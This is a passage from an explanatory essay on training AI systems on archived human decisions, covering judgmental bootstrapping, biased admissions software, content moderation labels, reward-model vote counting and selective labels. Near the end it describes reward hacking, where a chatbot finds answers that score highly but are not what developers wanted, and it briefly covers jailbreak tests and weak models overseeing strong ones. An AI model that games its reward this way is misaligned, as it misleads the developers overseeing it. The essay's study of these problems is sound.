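The success of these models might seem to prove that experts have good policies and merely apply them badly. Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, tested this in 1974 by replacing the judge's weights with random ones. They kept only the direction of each input, so that a higher test score always counted in an applicant's favour, and they built ten thousand random models for each study. They also tried giving every input the same weight. Dawes reports these correlations with the truth:

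| What the judges had to predict | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois students' grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
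| Values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the model of the judge every time, and random weights beat it in three of five studies. The experts mostly contributed knowledge of which inputs matter and in which direction. Dawes concludes that people are good at selecting and coding information but bad at combining it.

If an application comes down to a few numbers and everyone knows which way each should count, the agency could add them up with equal weights and might do better than by training a model to imitate its officers. This objection to training on an archive has less force in content moderation, where a classifier has to deal with thousands of words. Nobody could say in advance which way "compost" should count, so the classifier has to learn each word's direction as well as its weight from the archive.

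### How often the model wins

Later reviews confirm the effect, though it is modest for experts. Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that these models improve judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, a working paper, combined results from 259 tasks in 78 papers. The average accuracy was 0.55 for judges and 0.64 for models of them. (The final version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.)

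The gap of 0.09 probably overstates the models' advantage. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the models' accuracy from the equation, as G × Re, without testing the models on new cases. Many of the tasks were also laboratory exercises whose designers had generated the right answers from the inputs, so the judges had no outside knowledge to use.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, chose 52 tasks that were closer to real decisions. The model beat the judges in 42 of them, and its average gain across all 52 was 0.07. The average gain was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, and the gain over experts was within the margin of error of zero. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from replacing inexperienced judges.

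C also varies with how judges get their information. Karelaia and Hogarth found that it averaged 0.03 when experimenters gave judges the inputs, and 0.13 when judges had to find or infer the inputs themselves. The forum's moderator found some of the inputs by opening the old threads, and is much harder to replace with a model than a moderator who sees only the post for ten seconds.

The format of the inputs can determine whether a model beats the reviewer it imitates. In a 1976 study by Libby, 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and models of them 72%, a rare case in which the humans did better. Goldberg then rescaled the firms' financial ratios, many of which had lopsided distributions, and refitted the models. After this change, 72% of the models beat the officers they imitated. Because the officers and firms were the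 same in both analyses, one model's failure is weak evidence that a better model isn't possible.

### Errors that reviewers share

Averaging cancels out noise because it pushes decisions in different directions, but it doesn't remove a bias that pushes most reviewers the same way. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning from the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share misconceptions about what a piece of information is worth, a model of them will use it badly too.

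In the lens model equation, such misconceptions lower G, which limits both the judge and the model. In Goldberg's data, the model of the 29 psychologists' average rating scored 0.33, while the best possible weights on the same 11 scores would have reached 0.46. Neither formula contains noise, so the difference comes from the weights, and averaging 29 psychologists' ratings was not enough to correct them.

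An automated adjudicator can even make a shared bias worse. Suppose a hundred nearly identical jokes on the gardening forum should all stay up. If moderators wrongly remove 30 of them, a well-trained classifier gives such jokes a removal probability of 0.3. A system that removes only posts above 0.5 leaves them all up, so it is right every time, while the moderators were right 70% of the time. But if moderators wrongly remove 60, the probability is 0.6 and the system removes all hundred, so it is wrong every time, while the moderators were right 40% of the time.

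Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, wrote a program to reduce the work of choosing applicants for interview. The hope was that it would also remove inconsistencies in how staff selected applicants, according to an account reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving automated systems. According to the database's *Incident 43*, the program used past admissions data, and the school made it the main method of initial screening after it reached a 90–95% match with the selection panel's choices.

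In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Burke and Collier, told Britain's Commission for Racial Equality that the program discriminated against women and people with non-European-sounding names. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. The editorial *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988, reproduced in the AI Incident Database) estimates that up to 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

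A high rate of agreement with the panel could not have revealed the problem. If the panel itself would have unfairly turned away those 60 applicants, who were 3% of the 2,000, a fair program would have agreed with the panel three percentage points less often, and the school would have judged the fairer program less accurate.

There is good reason to think the prejudice came from people. Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls being ostracised for reporting the program and being told that the school now risked being overrun by poor-quality applicants from ethnic minorities. Applicants from ethnic minorities were also at a disadvantage nationally, which one school's software can't explain. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990. After adjusting for qualifications and some other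 differences, it found that applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted, and that having a European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did.

Software does make such a bias easier to prove. An investigator can enter the same application twice under different surnames and compare the results. The same test is less conclusive with a human panel, which might remember the first application or might have changed its mind.

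### Can a stronger model see past its teachers?

Unlike Franglen's program, which contained no knowledge of medicine or fairness, a modern language model has learnt a great deal before it is trained on archived decisions. It might therefore recognise some of the reviewers' errors. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested a version of this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023).

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" trained a small model, at about the level of GPT-2, on the correct answers to a task and had it label new examples. The paper then fine-tuned the much more capable GPT-4 on those labels, including the wrong ones. GPT-4 usually did better than the small model. It already had much of the necessary ability, so the labels mostly had to show it which task to do.

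They also trained GPT-4 on the correct answers to measure the gain. If the small model is right 60% of the time, GPT-4 trained on correct answers 90%, and GPT-4 trained on the small model's flawed labels 75%, then GPT-4 has recovered half of the gap. On standard language tasks, it recovered close to 80% of the gap when the training method also rewarded it for keeping its own confident answers where they conflicted with the labels. But ordinary fine-tuning recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. That task is the closest to adjudication, so the result is discouraging, although the models are now old.

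These gains come from a different source than Goldberg's. His equations contained no knowledge beyond the psychologists' ratings, while GPT-4 had knowledge of its own. That knowledge helps only if it is free of the teacher's errors. Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that the strong student gains much only if its knowledge differs in useful ways from the weak teacher's. A language model learns from text that people wrote, so it may have picked up a common prejudice before it is trained on the decisions of reviewers who share it. Burns and colleagues warned that future models may be very good at predicting what people would say, including their errors, which would make those errors easy to copy.

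### Meta and the meaning of a mistake

In its March announcement, Meta wrote that AI does not replace human judgement but helps to apply it more consistently. This is close to the argument for judgmental bootstrapping. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools use large language models, but Meta did not say in the announcement whether it trains them on reviewers' decisions, its written rules or something else. The tools could be more accurate than reviewers for reasons unrelated to distillation.

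Meta reported early results in which its AI systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. It promised to deploy the systems only once they consistently did better than its existing methods. By June, it was aiming to give AI more than 90% of the review work for certain formats by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

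In November, Meta reported less striking results, with 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found. The 13% is an average. If Meta counted mistakes the same way both times and the systems still do as well on sexual solicitation, they must improve on humans by less than 13% in some other areas, and they may do worse than humans in some.

That would fit what Meta's employees told the Guardian. According to Harrison Dupré, they said that the systems often remove posts they shouldn't, that some teams have shrunk to half or two-thirds of their former size, and that users now find it harder to get a wrong decision corrected. Meta replied with the November figures and pointed out that users can appeal. The employees are a few insiders who probably hear more about failures than successes, so their account can't establish an error rate, but an average can't refute it either. Suppose that human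 reviewers make 100 mistakes per 1,000 decisions in every language, while AI makes 80 per 1,000 in English and 150 per 1,000 in other languages. If 90% of decisions concern English posts, AI's overall rate is 87 per 1,000, which is exactly 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers make, even though it makes 50% more on posts in other languages.

To count mistakes, Meta must have compared the AI's and the reviewers' decisions with some other decision, which it did not identify in either the March announcement or the November statement. If a mistake meant disagreeing with the original reviewer, the reviewers would never be wrong and no AI could beat them.

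Using the verdict of a panel of senior reviewers as the reference handles noise well, but any bias the panel shares with the AI will count as accuracy. Successful appeals would be a worse reference. They reveal a wrongful removal only when the user manages to appeal, so making appeals harder would appear to reduce mistakes. A ruling from the policy's writers would show whether a decision follows the rules, but it wouldn't reveal a bad rule.

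The result also depends on which humans the AI was compared with. Commercial moderators often decide within seconds, and the lens model equation predicts that hurried, inconsistent judges are the easiest to beat. A system that makes 13% fewer mistakes than they do might still make more than a reviewer who has five minutes, the whole conversation and a good command of the language. Meta could find out by giving such reviewers a random sample of posts in each language, without showing them what the AI or the first moderator decided. This will be harder to arrange if Meta keeps fewer reviewers.

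## What the record leaves out: the question asked, the reasons and the disagreement

The forum's table leaves out the question the moderator was answering, the reasons for the answer, and any disagreement among moderators. These gaps can mislead a model trained on the table. Most fixes start with recording more information.

### Facts and violations

Suppose the forum had no archive of removals, but a university had paid people to read thousands of comments and mark any that contained a threat. Rule 4 forbids threats, so training a classifier on these marks seems safe. The marks are descriptive labels, which record whether a feature is present, while removals are normative labels, which record whether a post breaks a rule. If the rule forbids exactly that feature, the two kinds of label ought to match.

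*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that people often judge an item differently when asked whether it has the features a rule forbids than when asked whether it breaks the rule. The researchers invented four codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a building's rules about dogs, and guidelines for forum comments. Each code forbade three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code they took 2,000 photographs or short texts, and 20 people labelled each item under each of two conditions. In the descriptive condition, people saw no rule and said whether each feature was present. The researchers counted a violation if a person reported any of the three. In the normative condition, people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then chose the features that justified their answer.

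People reported the forbidden features more often than they reported a broken rule. For meals and dogs, the share of people whose answers amounted to a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher in the descriptive condition. For clothing and comments, the difference was less than 8 points. Results differed significantly between the two conditions for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Among meals that people found hard to agree on, it was 63%.

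The researchers tested whether the gap arose because people in the normative condition knew more about the setting, since a skirt might count as short in an office and not at a party. They added a third condition, which described the setting but not the rule, and the gap remained. The order in which people judged the violation and the features made no significant difference either. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people gave the benefit of the doubt when judging violations, since a wrong accusation is more likely to harm someone than a wrong description. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly, and nobody in the experiment faced a penalty.

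The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested them against normative labels. In all four settings, models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. On average, the loss of accuracy was about the same as from corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. On the forum comments, switching from a small model to a larger one improved accuracy by 2.1%, while training the small model on normative labels improved it by 5.5%. The comment results varied a lot between training runs, so that comparison is the least certain.

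This is a good reason to prefer an archive of real rulings to a larger and cheaper set of factual labels. But real rulings carry the prejudices of the people who made them, as the admissions program at St George's did. Balagopalan and colleagues would rather collect new normative labels under conditions designed to limit bias, which costs more. At a minimum, they want developers to publish the question that labellers answered, and users to test a model on normative labels from the setting where it will be used.

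An archive of rulings can also mix answers to different questions. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied moderation logs from 24 subreddits and found that almost 40% of the comments were in the logs because moderators had put a whole thread under review. If moderators delete a thread about slug pellets because users have started insulting each other, a polite comment about dosage gets the same label as the insults. A classifier trained on single comments will then learn that the polite comment broke a rule. A column showing whether each decision concerned a comment or a thread would prevent this.

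### Two rules that fit the same verdicts

Even when every label answers the right question, several rules may fit the answers. Take an archive of three comments:

| Comment | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The mods here are power-mad idiots. | Removed |
| Only an idiot of a mod would delete my slug thread. | Removed |
| My courgettes have mildew again. | Left up |

"Remove insults" and "remove any comment that mentions moderators" both fit all three verdicts. But the first rule would leave up a new comment that says "Thanks to the mod who fixed my link", while the second would remove it. Adding a thousand more comments like the original three wouldn't help distinguish the rules. The archive would need a case on which the rules give different verdicts, such as an insult aimed at a neighbour. A held-out test from the same table can't expose the problem either, because both rules would match every verdict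 in it.

*Decoding the Rule Book* found signs of this error in real data. The study used chatbots to write 50 comments that contained the word "mod" but criticised no one. Of 60 classifiers, each trained on one subreddit's removals, 16 flagged all 50 comments. In 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the dataset that contained "mod", so flagging every comment with that word would have worked well in training.

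Those moderators may really remove almost any mention of themselves, in which case the classifiers are right. But the dataset has equal numbers of removed and surviving comments, while on Reddit only about 5% of comments are typically removed. If "mod" comments are removed 90% of the time in the balanced data, they are nine times as common among removed comments as among survivors. With 5 removed comments for every 95 survivors, the odds of removal are 9 × 5 to 95, or about 32%. Most comments mentioning a moderator would then stay up, and a classifier that flags all of them would usually be wrong.

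The most direct fix is to record reasons. If the moderator had typed "insult" beside the first two removals, that would have settled which rule applied. But moderators rarely do this. Of the 3.7 million comments in the logs Alipour and colleagues studied, only 594,000, or 16%, came with a reason they could interpret.

When the record omits the reasons for a decision, researchers can try to infer them. *Decoding the Rule Book* trains a model to predict whether moderators removed a comment by splitting the comment at random into two parts, scoring each part separately and adding the scores. Because the model is trained on fragments, it can also score a phrase on its own. In the fantasy football subreddit, phrases such as "should I use" scored high. That fits a written rule against starting threads about one's own team, but the data didn't show whether the comments came from such threads. In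 a subreddit about games, the names of some games and companies scored high, and the researchers found that moderators had often removed criticism of those companies.

These phrases are clues to a rule, and a moderator has to confirm them, since "should I use" breaks no rule by itself. But the clues can reveal something the official rules don't. In the fantasy football subreddit, ChatGPT's F1 score was 0.32 when given only the subreddit's name and 0.48 when also given the rules. A model trained on the subreddit's past removals reached 0.82. Across all the subreddits, giving ChatGPT the rules didn't help.

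### Letting precedents decide

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, turned the common-law use of precedent into a procedure that people or language models can follow:

1. The system retrieves past cases whose text resembles the new case, using embeddings.
2. A person or a language model goes through them and marks each one as a precedent or as not applicable.
3. The system derives the verdict from the decisions in the cases marked as precedents.

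For the comment thanking a moderator, the system would probably retrieve both removals because they also mention moderators. A sensible reviewer would mark them as not applicable, since the new comment insults nobody. That would supply the reason missing from the archive, and later readers could see from the marks which old cases supported the verdict.

Chen and Zhang compared this procedure with written guidelines in five groups, with participants drawn from each group. In three Reddit communities, the task was to decide whether a comment should stay up. In two groups of people with different experiences of online abuse, the task was to predict how toxic the group would find a post. Precedents improved accuracy significantly in four of the five groups, by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and by 21 to 33 points for language models.

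For people, those gains depended on making the precedents binding. After marking the 15 retrieved cases, participants also gave their own verdict, which could differ from the precedents. In the four groups that had improved, these free verdicts were not significantly better than verdicts based on written guidelines. People seem to have been better at recognising similar cases than at predicting the group's decision. In the remaining group, a subreddit where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than those based on guidelines, and binding precedents brought no significant gain. Chen and Zhang suspect this is because its moderators tolerate ambiguous posts.

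Accuracy here means agreement with the group's recorded decisions or ratings, as it does in other tests against an archive. Binding precedents are therefore an improvement only where those decisions or ratings are mostly right.

### How often reviewers disagree

Disagreements like the one over the compost post are common. Alipour and colleagues examined five years of logs containing 4.3 million approvals and removals. They called a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on the same item. Disputed cases made up 13.5% of the actions.

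The 24 subreddits had chosen to publish their logs, and most were political or controversial, so the rate may be lower elsewhere on Reddit. But the logs contain only disagreements that led somebody to reverse a decision, so they would leave out the argument over the compost post, where the colleague gave way.

Nearly half of the disputed actions belonged to cases involving a bot, and many of those disputes were corrections of crude keyword filters. One subreddit's filter for transgender topics removed a comment because the word "entrenched" contains "tren". A language model should find these cases easy. Alipour and colleagues gave six models a comment and its subreddit's name, description and rules, and asked whether to approve or remove the comment. The best model had an average F1 of 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and 0.59 where a person had reversed a bot. Where people had disagreed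 with each other, it scored 0.51, and guessing would score about 0.5 because the sample contained equal numbers of approvals and removals.

Newer models might do better on the easier cases. But a low score on cases where moderators disagreed doesn't prove poor judgement, because the researchers treated the last moderator's action as correct. If two competent people read a comment differently, the "right" answer may depend on who looked last. The last moderator had on average only 51 days' more experience than the one they overruled.

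People who compare chatbot answers for RLHF also disagree. In *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data, human labellers agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time on 300 pairs of answers. *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, gave its labellers four options. All three labellers chose the same option on 39% of items, exactly two did on 53%, and all three differed on 8%. On average, two labellers agreed about 57% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

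Agreement can also be high because a company has selected people who agree. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that one of OpenAI's four criteria for choosing labellers was agreement with its own researchers. This criterion may remove careless workers, but it also removes careful ones who disagree with the researchers, and nobody can recover their views from the finished dataset.

### Slips and lasting disagreements

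Some disagreement is noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for people who contradicted themselves in PRISM, a collection of ratings by 1,500 people from 75 countries. The typical labeller gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated. Some of these differences may have been justified, because the prompts were not identical. Still, a developer who counts every split vote as a clash of values will overestimate how much people's values differ.

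Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, proposed a way to separate real disagreement between people from accidental inconsistency in their answers. They assume that each person has a primary label for each item, meaning the answer that person would give most often if asked repeatedly. They then estimate how often people depart from that label by accident. This is possible with some datasets because the same person was asked the same question twice.

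A simplified version shows the idea. Suppose that people give two different answers to a repeated question 18% of the time. If slips are independent, this implies that each answer is a slip 10% of the time, since 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If 10% of people call a comment toxic, they could all have slipped. But if 34% do, then the share q who really consider it toxic satisfies

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.34

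so q is 0.3. Nearly all of the apparent minority is real, and asking everyone again wouldn't make it disappear.

Gordon and colleagues then compared a classifier's decisions with each person's primary label instead of the majority's label, which developers normally use. Their measure, ROC AUC, is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Developers had reported 0.95 on a popular toxicity task. Measured against primary labels, even a classifier that predicted every majority label would score only 0.73. The change made little difference for tasks such as recognising objects in photographs. So the low ceiling for toxicity comes from disagreement among the people who will live with the decisions, and a better classifier can't raise it.

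### Choosing a jury

When people disagree about whether a forum should remove a post, either decision will leave somebody unhappy. Training on majority labels favours whichever group did most of the labelling, often without anyone having chosen that group. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes the choice explicit. Its system learns to predict how each individual labeller would rate a new comment. The person in charge then specifies the make-up of a jury, for instance six women and six men. The system draws matching labellers from the dataset, predicts their ratings and combines them into a verdict. It repeats the draw many times so that the result doesn't depend on one set of jurors.

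Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for judging toxic comments. Their juries had 2.9 times the proportion of non-White people found in the original dataset and 31.5 times the proportion of non-binary people. Using these juries reversed 14% of the classifications. The system predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a model trained on combined labels.

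The 14% figure shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new verdicts are better. That depends on who ought to decide, and a moderator could just as easily fill the jury with friends. The jurors are also simulated by a model that has only the text to work from. Still, the only extra information the method needs in each row is who gave the label. The forum could add a column of moderator names or code numbers with almost no effort.

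### How a reward model counts votes

RLHF usually pools the comparisons from all labellers and gives each answer a single score. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but that the model never sees, such as the labeller's identity or the request to stop. They proved that when there is hidden context, the usual reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count, which scores each answer by its average chance of being preferred when people compare it with each of the others.

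The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score. Each comparison pushes the scores towards the recorded choice, so training settles when each answer's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its actual win rates. Under the usual formula, an answer with a higher score has a higher predicted total, so it must also have a higher actual total, which determines its Borda count.

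Suppose ten gardeners compare three answers to a question about slugs, which recommend pellets, nematodes (microscopic worms that kill slugs) and beer traps. Six gardeners rank pellets first, nematodes second and beer traps third. The other four garden organically and rank nematodes first, beer traps second and pellets third. Each row of the table gives the share of gardeners who prefer one answer to each of the others.

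| Answer | Over pellets | Over nematodes | Over beer traps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pellets | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Nematodes | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Beer traps | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Six in ten gardeners like pellets best, so pellets would beat either alternative in a straight vote. But nematodes have the highest average, so the reward model scores them highest. Fitting the usual formula to these figures puts nematodes about 0.31 above pellets. The model therefore predicts that only 42% of people prefer pellets to nematodes, when 60% do.

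This result may be reasonable, since nobody ranks nematodes last and a compromise may suit a mixed group. Its dependence on the beer traps, which nobody ranked first, is more worrying. Without that answer in the dataset, pellets would win by 60% to 40%. The developers' choice of which weak answers to include can therefore change which strong answer the chatbot learns to give.

Borda counts also reward tactical voting. If the six who like pellets claimed to prefer beer traps to nematodes, the averages would be 60% for pellets, 50% for beer traps and 40% for nematodes, so pellets would win. Paid labellers may have little reason to do this, but users who rate a product's political answers might.

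In other cases, the rule lets a majority's mild preference override a minority's strong one. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises on college admissions, most of whose users come from wealthy families. The wealthy users slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Poorer users may need that information to afford college. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They also show that the usual method ranks answers by average benefit when the hidden context is ordinary noise that affects every answer in the same way, so the problem comes from disagreement concentrated on particular answers.

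### Keeping the disagreement in the model

To address this problem, Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to output a range of possible scores for each answer, with a wide range indicating hidden context. They tested this on a dataset in which some people had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without telling the model which criterion each person had used. They then gave the model pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. The best of the new models did so 13% of the time when the researchers judged each answer by the low end of its range, and its accuracy at recognising helpful answers was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. The improvement on jailbreaks depended on using the low end, because the same model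 preferred the harmful answer 32% of the time when judged by its average scores.

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) discusses two methods from 2024 that try to represent groups separately, heterogeneous RLHF and MaxMin-RLHF. MaxMin-RLHF aims to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. In the slug example it would probably choose nematodes, since the organic gardeners rank pellets last and everyone else ranks beer traps last. But *Hidden Consensus* objects that a method can take account of many groups and still reduce several acceptable answers to one.

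That objection is stronger for chatbots than for moderation. The forum has to either remove the compost post or leave it up, but a chatbot can describe both pellets and nematodes, or ask whether the user gardens organically. To learn to do this, the model needs data showing that more than one answer was acceptable. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* points out that people labeling preference data can seldom say they are indifferent between two answers.

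### Sending disputes to a panel

Moderation teams can also use predicted disagreement to decide when a second person should review a case. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) built *Venire*, a system for Reddit that learns from a moderation log how each moderator tends to decide. When a new case arrives, it predicts every moderator's vote and recommends a panel if a dispute seems likely. It learns from individual decisions labeled with the moderator's name, so it doesn't need an archive in which several people judged the same post.

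A panel helps most when the first reviewer holds a minority view. If 80% of a large team would remove a post, one randomly chosen moderator goes against the majority 20% of the time, and a panel of three does so about 10% of the time. If the team is split evenly, a panel's verdict is as arbitrary as one person's. Koshy and colleagues found in simulations that sending the most divisive cases to panels did little to bring decisions into line with the majority. Sending cases where the first reviewer had departed from the predicted majority worked much better.

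With a large set of toxicity ratings, sending just over 30% of cases to panels in this way was almost as good as sending all of them. In a more realistic test, 34 people recruited online applied one subreddit's rule against rudeness and hostility. The system had far less data to learn from and had to send about 60% of cases to panels. It was 62% accurate at predicting which comments would divide people, the same as people who were asked to guess. A volunteer team might reasonably decide this isn't worth the extra work.

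A panel leaves a better record than a single moderator because it records several votes instead of one. Some of the moderators the researchers interviewed expected the votes to show which rules their team understood differently, and so to prompt a discussion. A moderator of a gardening and agriculture subreddit worried about delay, because a verdict on a post hardly matters after three days. Another suggested letting one moderator act at once and using the panel to hear appeals.

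## Cases that no reviewer ever decided

A panel can help only with posts that a moderator has opened. Moderators never open most posts on the gardening forum, because no member reports them and no filter catches them. The archive records how moderators judged the posts they opened, but a deployed model may have to judge every post.

### What a jailed defendant would have done

Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) described this difficulty using bail in *The Selective Labels Problem*. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for the trial, which means predicting whether the defendant would come back to court. The court can find out only if the judge releases the defendant. The labels are selective because the judge's decision determines which outcomes the court can record.

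Suppose judges released 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 70 of those 700 missed their court dates. From these records, we can't tell how many would have missed them if the judges had released everyone. The number could be anywhere from 70 (7%), if all 300 jailed defendants would have appeared, to 370 (37%), if none would have.

Researchers can get a single figure by assuming that jailed and released defendants with similar files would have behaved alike. But judges may know things that aren't in the file. For example, a defendant with a clean record might say in court that they don't intend to return. The judge jails this defendant, and the archive still shows that people with clean records nearly always come back. A model given only the file would release the next such defendant, and a test on released defendants wouldn't reveal the mistake. When judges have information that the file omits,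 *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only partial answers, and getting a single figure requires assumptions like the one above.

The problem also affects lending. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that testing a lending model only on approved applicants misrepresents its accuracy and fairness for all applicants. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers have known about a closely related problem, verification bias, since the 1980s. If doctors order the definitive test only for some patients, evaluating a cheaper test on those patients alone gives a misleading picture of how well it works.

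One response is to ask experts to guess the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients whose recovery nobody could observe, and evaluates models on these patients separately from those with known outcomes. This is better than ignoring these patients, but the experts may share the treating doctors' misconceptions.

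### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, recovered some of the missing information from differences between judges. As the review *Man and machine* (2026) explains, the courts in their data assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges released more people than others. An invented example shows why this helps:

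| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Released | 600 | 800 |
| Missed court | 60 | 120 |

Random assignment makes the two groups of defendants alike on average. The lenient judge released 200 more people and had 60 more missed court dates, so about 30% of the extra people missed court. That is three times the rate among the people the strict judge released. It is an estimate of how often some of the people the strict judge jailed would have missed court if released.

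The same records can test a model, using a method that Lakkaraju and colleagues call contraction. The test starts with the 800 people whom the lenient judge released, because the records show whether each of them missed court. It then removes the 200 whom the model rates as riskiest, as if they had been jailed. If only 45 of the remaining 600 missed court, the model did better than the strict judge, who also released 600 people, 60 of whom missed court. In one simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime.

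Contraction provides no information about the 200 people whom even the lenient judge jailed. It may also make the model look better than it is, since the lenient judge may have jailed some of them for good reasons that aren't in the file.

Besides random assignment, comparing lenient and strict judges requires that the judge affect the outcome only through the decision itself (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025, *Leniency Designs*). If a lenient judge also phoned defendants to remind them of their court date, for example, the calls would bias the comparison.

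The 30% estimate also depends on monotonicity, which here means that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, plus some others. Suppose instead that the lenient judge is unusually hard on shoplifters, and releases 300 people whom the strict judge would jail but jails 100 shoplifters whom the strict judge would release. If 66 of the 300 missed court and 6 of the 100 would have missed it if released, every number in the table stays the same, but the true rate among the 300 is 22%.

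Judges can also differ in skill. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example in which each judge rules on 600 negligent people and 400 careful ones. The most accurate judge finds 590 people liable, including 20 careful ones. The least accurate finds only 510 liable, including 180 careful ones. The first judge looks stricter but is much less likely to find a careful person liable. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show how to test for a weaker form of monotonicity, so researchers can catch some violations.

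### Why approvals matter

Comparing strict and lenient moderators wouldn't help much on the gardening forum. Its moderators choose which posts to open, so posts aren't assigned at random. Also, no moderator opens a post that nobody reports.

A removal in the archive therefore depends on two things:

P(removed) = P(reviewed) × P(removed, if reviewed)

An angry post about hosepipe bans might have a 40% chance of review and, if reviewed, a 30% chance of removal, or 12% overall. A polite post that secretly advertises the writer's seed shop might have a 5% chance of review and, if reviewed, a 90% chance of removal, or 4.5% overall. A classifier trained to separate removed posts from all the others would partly learn which posts people report, so it would give the angry post a higher score, even though moderators who read both would be three times as likely to remove the advertisement.

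Samory (2021), in *On Positive Moderation Decisions*, measured the effect using logs from 49 Reddit communities that chose to publish every moderation decision. The logs include approvals, which researchers seldom get to see. Samory compared approved comments with removed ones and with those no moderator had reviewed. Approved comments contained more anger, toxicity and swearing than unreviewed ones, and in these respects resembled removed comments. Many were about race, politics or the moderators themselves. They also had the highest user scores of the three groups.

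Samory then trained simple word-based classifiers for each community, using equal numbers of each kind of comment. The table gives their median accuracy.

| Training comments | Telling removed from unreviewed | Telling removed from approved |
|---|---|---|
| Removed and unreviewed | 74% | 58% |
| Removed and approved | 60% | 66% |

The classifiers in the first row recognised only 46% of approved comments as acceptable, when guessing would get 50%. A developer with no approved comments to test on would report 74% accuracy and miss this failure.

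Modern language models would probably score higher than these classifiers, but they would have the same problem with the labels. A better model might only learn to predict more accurately what people report. Real decisions are also harder than the ones in this test, because Samory excluded comments that had received conflicting actions from moderators.

Samory looked for a substitute for approval records that developers could use when they can't get them. Training on unreviewed comments with the lowest user scores worked best, but it raised recognition of approved comments from 46% to 54%, which is barely better than guessing. An organisation that runs its own moderation can do much better by recording "reviewed and kept" separately from "never reviewed".

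### Answers that nobody compared

In RLHF, people compare answers that earlier models wrote. Training then changes the chatbot, so the reward model has to score answers unlike any in its archive. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, attributes reward hacking to this mismatch. In reward hacking, the chatbot finds answers that score highly but aren't what the developers wanted.

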